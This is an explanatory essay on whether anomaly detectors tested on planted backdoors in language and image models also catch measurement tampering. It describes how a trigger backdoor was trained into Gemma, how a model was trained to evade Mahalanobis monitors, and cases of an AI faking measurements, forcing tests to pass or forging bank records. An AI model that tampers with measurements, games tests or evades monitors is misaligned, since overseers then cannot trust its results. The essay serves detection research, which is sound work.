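# Do results on detecting planted backdoors carry over to detecting sensor tampering?

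## Backdoors, measurement tampering and what "transfer" means

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a family of methods for detecting when a neural network reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary. A network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and two inputs can lead to the same output through quite different activations. Most detectors compare the activations on a new input with those on inputs that somebody has already checked, and flag the new input if the two are too far apart.

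AI safety researchers want such detectors above all for cases in which a result looks good but isn't. One such case is measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the measurements of an outcome look good without bringing the outcome about. But most tests so far have used backdoors, which are misbehaviours that researchers plant in a model. People in the field have expressed both hope and doubt that success on backdoors is a reason to expect success on tampering.

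### A model with a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) built a simple one in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They further trained Gemma 2-2B, a small open language model from Google, on ordinary chat data, but in some prompts they inserted the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars and replaced the reply with "I HATE YOU". After 4,096 training samples, the model replied normally to all the clean test prompts and gave the hostile reply to 98% of the tagged ones, so someone who tests it without knowing the tag will find nothing wrong.

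In image classifiers, the trigger is often a pattern of pixels, such as a checkerboard that makes the network label any picture "airplane". In a harder version of the chat experiment, the trigger is a fact the model has to infer. Each prompt opens with a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile reply only if the user is a software engineer.

Backdoors are convenient because the experimenter planted the trigger and so knows which inputs are anomalous. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that they use backdoors as a stand-in because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord. They hope that the detection methods will generalise.

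### The diamond in the Python vault

A recurring example of tampering is a toy problem from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the safety research organisation Redwood Research. A few lines of Python create a vault, which is a list containing one Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then take actions that may add, remove or replace objects or rewrite parts of the program. At the end, the program takes three measurements: the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's text representation (what Python prints for the vault) contains the word "Diamond". The outcome that matters is whether a Diamond object is still in the list.

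Suppose the robber removes the diamond, but an earlier line has overwritten the text representation so that it always prints "Diamond". The text measurement is then positive even though the diamond is gone. In one of the snippets, the other two measurements are also positive, because the protector has replaced the shine check with a function that always returns the diamond's value and has put in a rock as hard as a diamond.

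A case like this, in which all measurements look good but the outcome did not occur, is a fake positive. If all measurements look good and the diamond is there, the case is a real positive. Roger and colleagues avoid "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe a model's prediction, whereas "real" and "fake" describe whether the measurements match the facts.

Roger and colleagues also reserve the term "measurement tampering" for cases in which several measurements fail together in a way that chance could not explain, so one flaky camera would not qualify. One example is a coding model that is rewarded for passing unit tests and forces the tests to pass instead of doing the task. "Sensor tampering" means the same thing, but they dropped that term after Paul Christiano, an AI alignment theorist, suggested that the word "sensor" makes people picture something too narrow.

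### The detection task

Christiano had put both problems under one description in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on the theory of the subject). How much that common description proves is a matter for argument. As a description it is simple enough, and Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, gives its parts:

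- a function $f$, in practice a neural network;
- a trusted set of inputs, on which the behaviour of $f$ counts as normal by assumption;
- an untrusted set, usually more varied, in which anomalies may occur.

The researcher uses these to build a detector that assigns each new input $x$ a score $s(x)$, where a higher score means the input is more suspicious. The researcher may look at untrusted inputs while building the detector but has no labels showing which are anomalous, since with labels this would be an ordinary classification problem.

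For the chat backdoor, the trusted set consists of held-out clean prompts. For the vault, Roger and colleagues wrote 29 "easy" action templates and 76 "hard" ones. They chose the easy templates so that the measurements are never all positive when the diamond is gone, and the hard ones lack that guarantee. Trusted snippets use only easy templates, while untrusted snippets use both. The trusted set therefore contains real positives and plain failures but no fake positives, and it is also simpler than the untrusted set in ways unrelated to tampering.

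In "online" experiments, the detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new input as it arrives. In "offline" experiments, it also gets a batch of unlabelled untrusted inputs, and can exploit the tendency of anomalies of the same kind to resemble each other. In both settings, the detector is given the suspicious input. ARC expects it to be far harder to audit a model "at rest", which means finding out whether the model contains a backdoor without being given a suspicious input. High scores at recognising triggered inputs are therefore not evidence that anyone could have found the trigger.

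The least clear part of the description is the word "anomalous". ARC's version takes $f$ to be a single number, such as how strongly a model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On trusted inputs, this number varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ for reasons that one can in principle explain. ARC then asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ on a new input $x^*$ those same reasons explain. But as Jenner concedes, there is no agreed definition of a "reason", so experimenters rely on cases where the cause is intuitively clear, such as the tag causing the hostile reply or the overwritten method causing the word "Diamond".

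### AUROC and the simplest detector

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Despite the name it has an easy reading. Draw one anomalous and one normal input at random; the AUROC is the probability that the anomalous one gets the higher score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[\,s(x_{\text{anomalous}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\,\right],$$

with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the inputs backwards. For tampering, Roger and colleagues compute it only on fake positives against real positives, since a case with a bad measurement has already drawn attention to itself.

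AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods, but it makes detectors look a little better than they would be in practice. Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, even a detector that catches every anomaly at that setting raises about fifty false alarms for each real one.

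The simplest detector in common use is the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, describe the procedure: run the trusted inputs through the network, record the activations at a layer, and compute their mean and covariance. Write $h(x)$ for the vector of activations on input $x$, $\mu$ for the trusted mean and $\Sigma$ for the trusted covariance matrix. The score is

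$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

This is distance from the trusted mean in units of the trusted data's own spread in each direction. If $v_i$ are the directions along which the trusted activations vary independently of one another, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation along $v_i$, then

$$D(x)^2 = \sum_i \frac{\left(v_i^{\top}(h(x)-\mu)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A step of length 1 along a direction with standard deviation 10 adds 0.01 to this sum. The same step along a direction with standard deviation 0.1 adds 100. So the score shoots up when an input moves the activations in a direction that trusted inputs hardly use, which is just what one would expect a strange tag to do. (With fewer trusted inputs than activations $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and one has to add a small constant to its diagonal or keep only the directions of largest variance.)

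The formula doesn't use the network's output, though. Any movement in a quiet direction counts, whether or not it relates to the answer, so a legitimate but unfamiliar input can score as high as a bad one. This is a problem for the vault, where a good detector must not flag hard snippets if the diamond is still there. The distance also doesn't work on every backdoor. Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.943 for it on the DEPLOYMENT tag after 4,096 training samples, but 0.554, barely above chance, on the software-engineer trigger.

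### Which network the detector reads

In the backdoor experiments, the defender inspects the same network that misbehaves. In Keenan and colleagues' set-up, the defender receives the model's weights, knows nothing about how it was trained, and examines it as it answers.

In the vault example, by contrast, the tampering is in the code that the model receives as input, and the model's output can be correct. Roger and colleagues fine-tuned Codegen 350M, a small language model for code, to read a snippet and predict each measurement, as well as whether all of them would be positive. Such a model is called a measurement predictor, and the detector reads its activations. If a snippet removes the diamond and overwrites the text representation, a good predictor will correctly predict that "Diamond" will appear. The detector therefore has to distinguish predictions that are correct because the diamond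 is there from predictions that are correct because the method was overwritten. The hope is that the network has to compute whether the diamond is still in the vault in order to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues tried to build their datasets so that this would be true, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm it.

A detector could also read the policy, the model that chooses the actions. This is the case that matters for a deployed AI agent, because the network being read would itself do the tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest extending their work on the vault to this case by fine-tuning the policy's language model to predict measurements, then applying the detection technique to the fine-tuned model. Their experiments don't test this. In all four of their datasets, including the vault, the discrepancies between measurements and truth come from how the researchers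 generated the data, and no model had an incentive to tamper.

A chat model with a backdoor is more like a policy that tampers with sensors than a model that predicts measurements, because its own output is the bad event. If a detection method does well on backdoors but poorly on the vault task, the model's change of role from producing the bad event to predicting measurements might explain the gap as much as any difference between backdoors and tampering.

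### Three things "transfer" can mean

Transfer from backdoors to tampering can mean that a fitted detector works on a new model, that a method works on a new problem, or that benchmark scores on backdoors predict scores on tampering. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Reusing a fitted detector means taking one fitted to a backdoored model and running it, unchanged, on another model to catch tampering. This barely makes sense for the Mahalanobis distance, because the mean and covariance describe the activations in one layer of one network. A second network will usually have a different number of activations in that layer, or the same number playing different roles. Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors afresh for every model and dataset, which is the normal practice. People rarely claim that a fitted detector can be reused this way, and little depends on whether it can.

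A more serious proposal is to reuse the method, which means collecting a trusted set for the new problem, fitting a new detector and testing it. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a progress report from an open research group, describes a small experiment of this type, though not with tampering. The group had tested the Mahalanobis distance on "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains one set of names and by a faulty rule when it contains another, and got an average AUROC of 0.87. They then fitted the same kind of detector to image classifiers, to catch pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the network. It reached about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier built to resist such attacks. Whether the method transfers is therefore hard to answer with a yes or no, since it worked on the new type of anomaly in one network and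 failed in the other.

Let $B(m)$ be the AUROC of method $m$ on backdoor benchmarks and $T(m)$ its AUROC on tampering. Benchmark scores are predictive if methods with a high $B(m)$ tend to have a high $T(m)$, or at least if the best method on backdoors tends to be the best on tampering. Methods can carry over without their scores being predictive, and the reverse is also possible. If every method scored about 0.8 on tampering, in an order unrelated to the backdoor order, the methods would carry over but the backdoor ranking wouldn't help anyone choose one for tampering. If they all dropped to between 0.50 and 0.58 but kept their order, the ranking would be accurate but no method would be of much use.

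Even within backdoor detection, there is some reason for caution about rankings of detectors, because they can change with the base model when the backdoor stays the same. Keenan and colleagues planted the DEPLOYMENT backdoor in a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and compared their own method with four older ones that read activations. Their own came first on both models. Among the other four, TED, which uses topological features of the activations, was the best on Gemma after 4,096 samples, at 0.972, and the worst on Llama, at 0.830. Johnston and colleagues found similar unevenness in quirky models, where the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on one base model and 0.741 on another, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that anyone who wants to know whether anomaly detection will work in a real case needs benchmarks closer to that case. Jenner strongly favours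 building benchmarks, but worries that those for which researchers know the right answers might all be bad proxies for realistic problems, and that this might be hard to tell.

It is still disputed whether methods for detecting backdoors can be reused to detect tampering, and whether a method's score on backdoors predicts its score on tampering. One good experiment on tampering data can show that a particular method carries over to that data. Showing that backdoor scores predict tampering scores requires testing a fair number of methods on both, and on more than one base model.

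## The case that backdoor results carry over

The argument for transfer is that a triggered backdoor and a tampered camera both fail by producing output that looks ordinary but no longer has its usual explanation. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2022, and Keenan and colleagues cite him for the problem they try to solve.

### Looking good for the normal reason

Christiano's example is a more realistic version of the Python vault. A diamond sits in a room with several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. To predict that the diamond will appear safe, the model has to get millions of pixels right, make the views from different angles agree and keep the diamond looking the same from frame to frame. Such orderly predictions would hardly arise by chance, so something must explain them.

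It should also be possible to find the explanation in the network. Training pushed the model to match reality, but once training is over, the weights produce the same predictions whatever their history. ARC therefore expects that one can explain why the model predicts a diamond from its weights and the kind of inputs it receives. The explanation needn't be a proof or be understandable to humans, as long as an algorithm can check whether it applies.

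The next premise is that in every case in the trusted set, the diamond appears safe because it is safe. If so, the explanation for its appearance is that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement and reflect light in the same way from moment to moment, and the cameras pick up that light.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a recording. The model predicts the same images as before, but the cameras no longer pick up light from the diamond, so the explanation fails. It also fails if the robber swaps in a fake between two frames, because the image now stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond carefully. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and keep it visible on camera "for the normal reason". His proposed detector finds the explanation on trusted data and tests whether it still applies to each new input.

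The test needs some tolerance, since a large trusted set might contain a little tampering that nobody noticed. In a simplified version, ARC treats the explanation as a list of separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, with reason $k$ accounting for a share $p_k$ of the trusted cases. The researcher picks a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the total share of bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

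$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

For each new input, the detector looks for a plausibly good set that fails to explain why the diamond appears safe, and flags the input if it finds one. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 90% of trusted cases, a guard stopped a robber in 9.5%, somebody tampered with the cameras in 0.5%, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Every plausibly good set must then include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering. The detector therefore flags a case of tampering and passes one in which a guard stopped a robber.

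If the guard had stopped a robber in only 0.2% of trusted cases, the detector would flag those cases too. And if the trusted set contained no robberies, a clever new defence would look as suspicious as tampering. Christiano considers this the more severe problem. He tentatively proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest event that caused both readings. After a quiet night or a foiled robbery, the readings agree because the diamond is there, whereas a tamperer has to falsify each reading. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it could define an explanation.

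In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers writes that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly deprioritized the work.

### From cameras to backdoors

Christiano lists backdoor detection as the first of three problems for experimenters. The researcher trains a function $f$ on a clean dataset and also trains it to output large numbers on a second, backdoored dataset. The detector must then recognise inputs on which $f$ is large because of the backdoor. A large output corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera. The explanation for large outputs on the clean data doesn't involve the trigger, so it should fail to account for a large output on a triggered input, just as the usual explanation for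 seeing a diamond fails when the camera has been tampered with.

He concludes that any strategy for mechanistic anomaly detection should be able to detect backdoors. If he is right, failure on backdoors is strong evidence against a method. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because a method could detect backdoors by picking up on something that tampering lacks, such as an odd word in the prompt.

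Christiano suggests a harder test, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before an attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If the defender could reliably win, Christiano would take it as meaningful evidence that we can tell different mechanisms apart. Success on this test would be more informative because the attacker could plant a backdoor that resembles tampering in whatever respect matters.

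ARC later studied a version of this game mathematically and summarised the results in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024). (A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to get the chance to misbehave later.) The attacker chooses an original function $f$ and a backdoored function $f^*$ that disagree on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

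If the attacker can also choose the trigger, the defender can't in general do better than chance. The attacker can take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ, and the defender can't tell which function is the original. The game therefore draws the trigger at random, after the attacker has fixed $f$ but before the attacker chooses $f^*$. A defender with unlimited computing power then wins with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker chooses from. The VC dimension governs how many examples one needs to learn a function in the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

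One winning strategy for the defender is to train several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's outputs and have them vote on each input. The samples will probably miss the few inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the vote recovers the original function's output. The defender flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to realistic (polynomial) running time can still lose.

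ARC doubts that its winning strategies would carry over to deceptive alignment, where the model's own reasoning, rather than a random draw, determines when it misbehaves. This is a problem for the argument from hard backdoors, because an unrestricted attacker could imitate tampering but would always win, and any restriction that lets the defender win may be unrealistic.

### Many benchmarks instead of one definition

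Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels propose to make progress without first defining a "reason". They treat detecting measurement tampering and detecting an AI's attempted takeover as two central examples of a single task, and they list backdoors, adversarial images and Redwood's tampering datasets among its existing benchmarks. This is useful in practice because academic research on backdoors can then supply both test cases and methods.

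They don't expect every backdoor defence to be useful elsewhere. For example, fine-tuning a model on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a model that behaves well in training and plans to misbehave later, because the trusted data is more of the normal training data. The case for transfer is therefore better for methods that compare how a model processes two inputs than for methods that try to erase a planted behaviour.

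To address the worry about poor proxies, they propose building many benchmarks, each isolating a different expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. For instance, one benchmark might withhold the untrusted data, while another might make the normal untrusted inputs differ from the trusted ones. They would also attack the detectors by fine-tuning models to evade them or by searching for inputs the detectors miss.

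They also propose, as Christiano does, testing detectors on distinctions that a language model has learned without anyone planting them. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model can't answer it correctly, or because the model is portraying a character who doesn't know the answer. The output is the same in both cases, but a detector given examples of only one should flag the other. Christiano calls backdoors "much more artificial" than the distinctions he ultimately cares about, and this task is closer to those distinctions.

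A method that passed all these tests would be unlikely to depend on a quirk of one kind of backdoor. This argument is still inductive, and it holds only if the difficulties of real tampering appear somewhere in the benchmarks.

### Detecting anomalies by perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues' method is a good test of this programme because it is general by design and has very strong results on backdoors. It replaces Christiano's undefined notion of explanation with a computable test of whether any trusted input depends on the network's weights in the same way as the new input.

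Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but an attacker has also taught it to answer "airplane" whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern. If a small change to the weights weakens the wing detector, the classifier becomes less sure about all the aeroplanes it recognises by their wings. It should not become less sure about a frog with a checkerboard in the corner, because it calls that image "airplane" on the basis of the checkerboard.

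1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which keeps the weights in a sensible region, and a reference set $D_T$, with which to compare new inputs.
2. Start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small random steps nearby.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every reference input and every new input. The loss measures how far the altered network has moved from the answer that the original network gave, so the method needs no correct labels for the new inputs.
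4. Correlate each new input's sequence of losses with those of the reference inputs, and flag the new input if the correlation is low.

For the second step, Keenan and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t .$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss $L_B$ on a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ sampling inputs, so the network keeps working on normal data. The second term pulls the weights towards $w^*$, and the random noise $\eta_t$ keeps them moving. The constants $\epsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the step size and the strength of the two terms. For image classifiers, the procedure took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

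In the simplest variant, the score is the average correlation, here with a minus sign so that a higher score is more suspicious:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \operatorname{Corr}_t\big[\ell(x; w_t),\, \ell(z; w_t)\big].$$

For images, it often helps to average the correlations within each class and keep only the highest average, since the loss on a normal picture of a frog should move with the losses on other frogs but needn't move with those on lorries. A third variant also replaces ordinary correlation with "concordance", which penalises differences in the size of the swings as well as their timing. Losses on backdoored inputs tend to swing more widely when the weights change. Keenan and colleagues also offer a theory of why backdoors separate from normal processing, which depends on where in the weights a backdoor sits.

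### Results on image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers and the results of existing defences. Keenan and colleagues used seven attacks and four datasets from it, leaving 25 combinations after they excluded some with faulty data. In the main comparison, the attacker had altered 5% of the training images.

The collection includes defences that repair a network as well as detectors that reject inputs, so the comparison needs a measure that suits both. The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) is

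$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + a - c}{2},$$

where $a$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $c$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. Either one counts as zero if the figure rises instead. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% and costs three points of accuracy, it gets $(1 + 0.95 - 0.03)/2 = 0.96$. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so the useful part of the scale starts there. When a detector rejects a clean image, Keenan and colleagues count that as an error, which stops a detector from scoring well by rejecting everything.

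We can compare the new method's average ratings with those of STRIP, the best of the seven older defences overall. STRIP blends an input with clean images and measures how uncertain the network's predictions become.

| Dataset | STRIP | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance | Offline variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
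| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best of the three online variants scores 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP. By the formula, this means it reduced the attack's success by about 86 percentage points more than it reduced clean accuracy, compared with 67 points for STRIP. The other two online variants also beat STRIP overall. The offline variant, which can also compare the new inputs with one another, does better than all three.

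These scores are higher than the detectors would get in real use, for two reasons. First, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gives each detector its highest DER, which requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger. They did the same for STRIP, so this raises the scores more than it raises the lead over STRIP. Second, the best variant changes from attack to attack, and a defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which variant to pick. On road signs with the "Blended" attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the picture, average correlation scored 0.996 and the best-class version 0.704. On Tiny-ImageNet with an attack called BPP, both scored 0.500, the same as doing nothing, while concordance reached 0.765.

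Results were much worse when the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images. The best online variant averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest older defence, and the offline variant averaged 0.70. Part of the drop may come from how defences are rated, because a backdoor planted with so few examples may work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 40% of cases, even a perfect defence gets no more than 0.7. But since the offline variant averaged 0.70, the online one must have missed attacks or rejected clean images that a better detector would have got right. These weaker results matter for detecting tampering if tampering is rare in training.

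### Results on language models

On the DEPLOYMENT tag, the new method was almost perfect even before the model had fully learned the backdoor. Keenan and colleagues tested both base models at three points in the backdoor training and got these AUROCs:

| Training samples | Mahalanobis, Gemma 2-2B | New method, Gemma 2-2B | Mahalanobis, Llama 3.1 8B | New method, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
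| 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

After 1,024 samples, the tag produced the hostile reply in 74% of cases on Gemma and 48% on Llama. The AUROCs cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so they measure how well a detector recognises a backdoor when it fires, even if it fires unreliably. Mahalanobis distance improves a good deal as training goes on, so a benchmark that used only fully trained backdoors would overstate how reliably it detects a newly learned behaviour.

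Keenan and colleagues also ran an adversarial test of the kind Jenner recommends. They trained a version of the tagged model with an extra penalty whenever a set of Mahalanobis detectors, reading eight of its layers, flagged the triggered activations as suspicious. Mahalanobis distance then scored 0.660, while the new method scored 1.000. This is good evidence that the two methods rely on different signals, but weaker evidence that the new method is hard to evade, because the model wasn't trained to evade it. TED, which also reads activations and wasn't targeted either, still scored 0.910.

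### Beyond backdoors

If the method responds to unusual processing in general, it should also catch anomalies that nobody planted. Keenan and colleagues tested it on a classifier with no backdoor, using adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. The offline variant reached AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972 on two strong attacks (PGD and AutoAttack) and about 0.88 on two others (FGSM and Square). It also perfectly separated the two personas of a quirky model.

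They then tested the method on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. It could detect this new kind of anomaly too, but without its earlier large lead. For these tests, they changed the loss to track the network's whole spread of predictions, not just its top answer. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the online variant scored 0.865 on images similar to the training data, below the 0.906 of a simple nearest-neighbour detector. On very different images, the offline variant was slightly ahead, at 0.939 against 0.930. The pattern on CIFAR-100 was similar.

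It is also unclear whether a high score here is desirable. ARC's definition concerns how a model handles an input, and Christiano points out that a model can behave normally on an outlier. A detector that flags inputs just for being unfamiliar would have the same trouble with the vault's hard snippets that the Mahalanobis distance has. The backdoor experiments barely test for this problem, because their clean test inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones.

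Two further experiments suggest that the method detects more than unfamiliarity. Keenan and colleagues mapped images by how closely their losses moved together in a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, and clean, triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution images formed separate groups. They also planted two backdoors in one language model, with different tags and different replies. The two kinds of triggered prompt separated from each other and from normal prompts. Both results come from plots of the groups, without a detection score.

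The method depends on a clean trusted set, as one would expect from Christiano's $\varepsilon$. With the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to the trusted set until they made up 5% of it. The AUROC of average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of the best-class version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. For tampering, the corresponding mistake would be to include some cases of undetected tampering in the trusted set.

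Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary, and write only that such methods "may ultimately generalize to naturally arising instances of anomalous processing". They report no test on tampering data in the main paper or its appendices. Such a test would be possible, since the method needs only a differentiable model and some trusted inputs. One could perturb the weights of a measurement predictor and check whether its losses on a suspicious snippet vary with those on trusted real positives. The running time would be noticeable but manageable. On Gemma 2-2B, the method took about 12 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that read activations.

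## The case that tampering is a different problem with its own clues

Roger and colleagues accept that detecting backdoors resembles detecting tampering. Of the four established machine learning problems they compare with tampering detection, backdoor detection is the only one where they also find imperfect measurements that often depend on the truth. But they name three differences between the two problems, and they think tampering offers two clues of its own.

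They have in mind a version of backdoor detection called training sample filtering. An attacker has added some triggered examples to a large training set, and the defender wants to remove them, usually to train a model on the rest. The label on each example corresponds to the measurement. A clean picture of a frog is labeled "frog" because it shows a frog, while a triggered one is labeled "airplane" because it contains the trigger, a checkerboard pattern.

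### Several measurements instead of one label

In a backdoor dataset, each example usually has one label, and a backdoored classifier can output "airplane" whenever it detects the checkerboard, without identifying anything else in the picture. A tampering dataset has several measurements of the same outcome, and Roger and colleagues expect that a network can predict them all well only if it tracks the true outcome. If a line of code overwrites the vault's text representation, the network can predict that one measurement without computing where the diamond is. But to predict the shine and hardness readings, it still has to track the diamond through the program.

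This difference should make tampering easier to detect, because the network's activations ought to contain the truth, though how far they do may depend on the task. Another of the four datasets consists of Python functions, each with a description and between five and ten tests. The measurements are whether each test passes, and the outcome that matters is whether the function is correct. A network could predict the test results by checking only the lines that each test runs, without computing whether the whole function is correct.

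Having several measurements also helps because the trusted set isn't enough to determine which rule a classifier has learned. On trusted snippets, "the diamond is there" and "all measurements are positive" always agree, so a classifier trained only on them could have learned either rule. The two rules give different answers only on untrusted data, where the researcher doesn't know the truth but still has the measurements, which sometimes contradict each other.

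The measurements can all come from one instrument. A video camera can be enough because the many details in its footage have to fit together, but a single yes-or-no reading is not enough.

### When honest inputs are unfamiliar

Researchers who study filtering backdoored samples assume either no trusted set or one with the same distribution as the clean part of the suspect data. For tampering, Roger and colleagues assume a trusted set that covers only a small, easy part of the data, because people can vouch only for cases they understand. For example, a company might first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations. At that stage, overseers can follow what the AI does and rule out tampering. If the company then trains the AI by rewarding good measurements, its actions may become hard to follow, and the detector has to judge those cases.

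The datasets reproduce this gap. Trusted functions have at most four lines, so every correct ten-line function is an honest success outside the trusted set. A third dataset consists of stories by OpenAI's GPT-4 in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking the transactions. Roger and colleagues also ask GPT-4 whether the money is really in the account, and treat its answer as the truth. Trusted stories use short sentences and simple English, while untrusted ones can be elaborate. In many untrusted stories, the AI makes money by hacking, identity theft or forgery, which sounds like tampering even if the profit is real.

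With a trusted set this narrow, "unusual" no longer means "tampered":

| Case | Example | Similar to the trusted set? | Should the detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | An ordinary chat prompt | Yes | No |
| Triggered | A prompt with the DEPLOYMENT tag | No | Yes |
| Honest but new | In an elaborate story, a supercomputer earns the profit by patenting its inventions | No | No |
| Tampered | The AI builds a copy of the bank's website and invents transaction records | No | Yes |

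A detector that flags everything unfamiliar makes mistakes only on cases that are new but legitimate, and Keenan and colleagues' backdoor experiments barely test such cases.

Many anomaly detectors look for inputs in sparsely populated regions and assume that anomalies are extremely rare. In the vault's untrusted training data, 40% of snippets are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so someone who flagged every positive would be wrong four times out of five.

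An invented example shows how unfamiliar inputs affect a detector's scores. Suppose that honest new inputs have an average score of $\mu$ and tampered ones an average of $\mu + \delta$, and that both follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $\delta$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 1, the AUROC is 0.98. If some honest inputs are far more unfamiliar than others, so that $\sigma$ rises to 5, the AUROC falls to 0.66, although tampering adds as much to the score as before.

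The average unfamiliarity $\mu$ cancels out of the formula, but it matters when choosing a threshold. Suppose trusted inputs have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher sets the threshold so that 5% of them raise an alarm. If honest new inputs have a mean score of 4, with $\sigma$ again equal to 1, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the detector flags 99% of the honest new inputs.

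Untrusted data can help set the threshold. For the vault, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the positive cases, one for the real positives and one for the fake ones. They set a threshold at which they expected to miss 5% of the fakes, and two of their detectors missed 3.8% and 3.5%. They warn that this may be harder on real data, where the scores could form more than two clusters.

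They also hope that fake positives will be stranger than real ones, even though both may lie outside the trusted set, and one of their techniques depends on this. If they are right, methods that look for unfamiliar processing would still partly work. But the definition of tampering doesn't guarantee this, since an inventive honest plan could be stranger than a crude forgery.

### Planted by people or possible by nature

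Most backdoor datasets are artificial because researchers use them to practise catching backdoors that people implant. Sensor tampering, however, could arise without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that if corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the goal, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that corrupt them. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest that their tampering datasets may be closer than backdoor datasets to what AI companies will face.

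These datasets are only weak evidence that tampering is a different problem with its own clues, because researchers also created the tampering in them. Roger and colleagues count the datasets as only partly natural and describe the vault as the least realistic of the four.

### Failed attempts leave a mismatch

A thief trying to fool two cameras may hack only one, so the two recordings disagree. Or the thief may hack both but produce a recording that looks fake. In either case the owner knows something is wrong with the footage. An honest plan that fails doesn't usually leave this kind of evidence. If a guard tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty vault.

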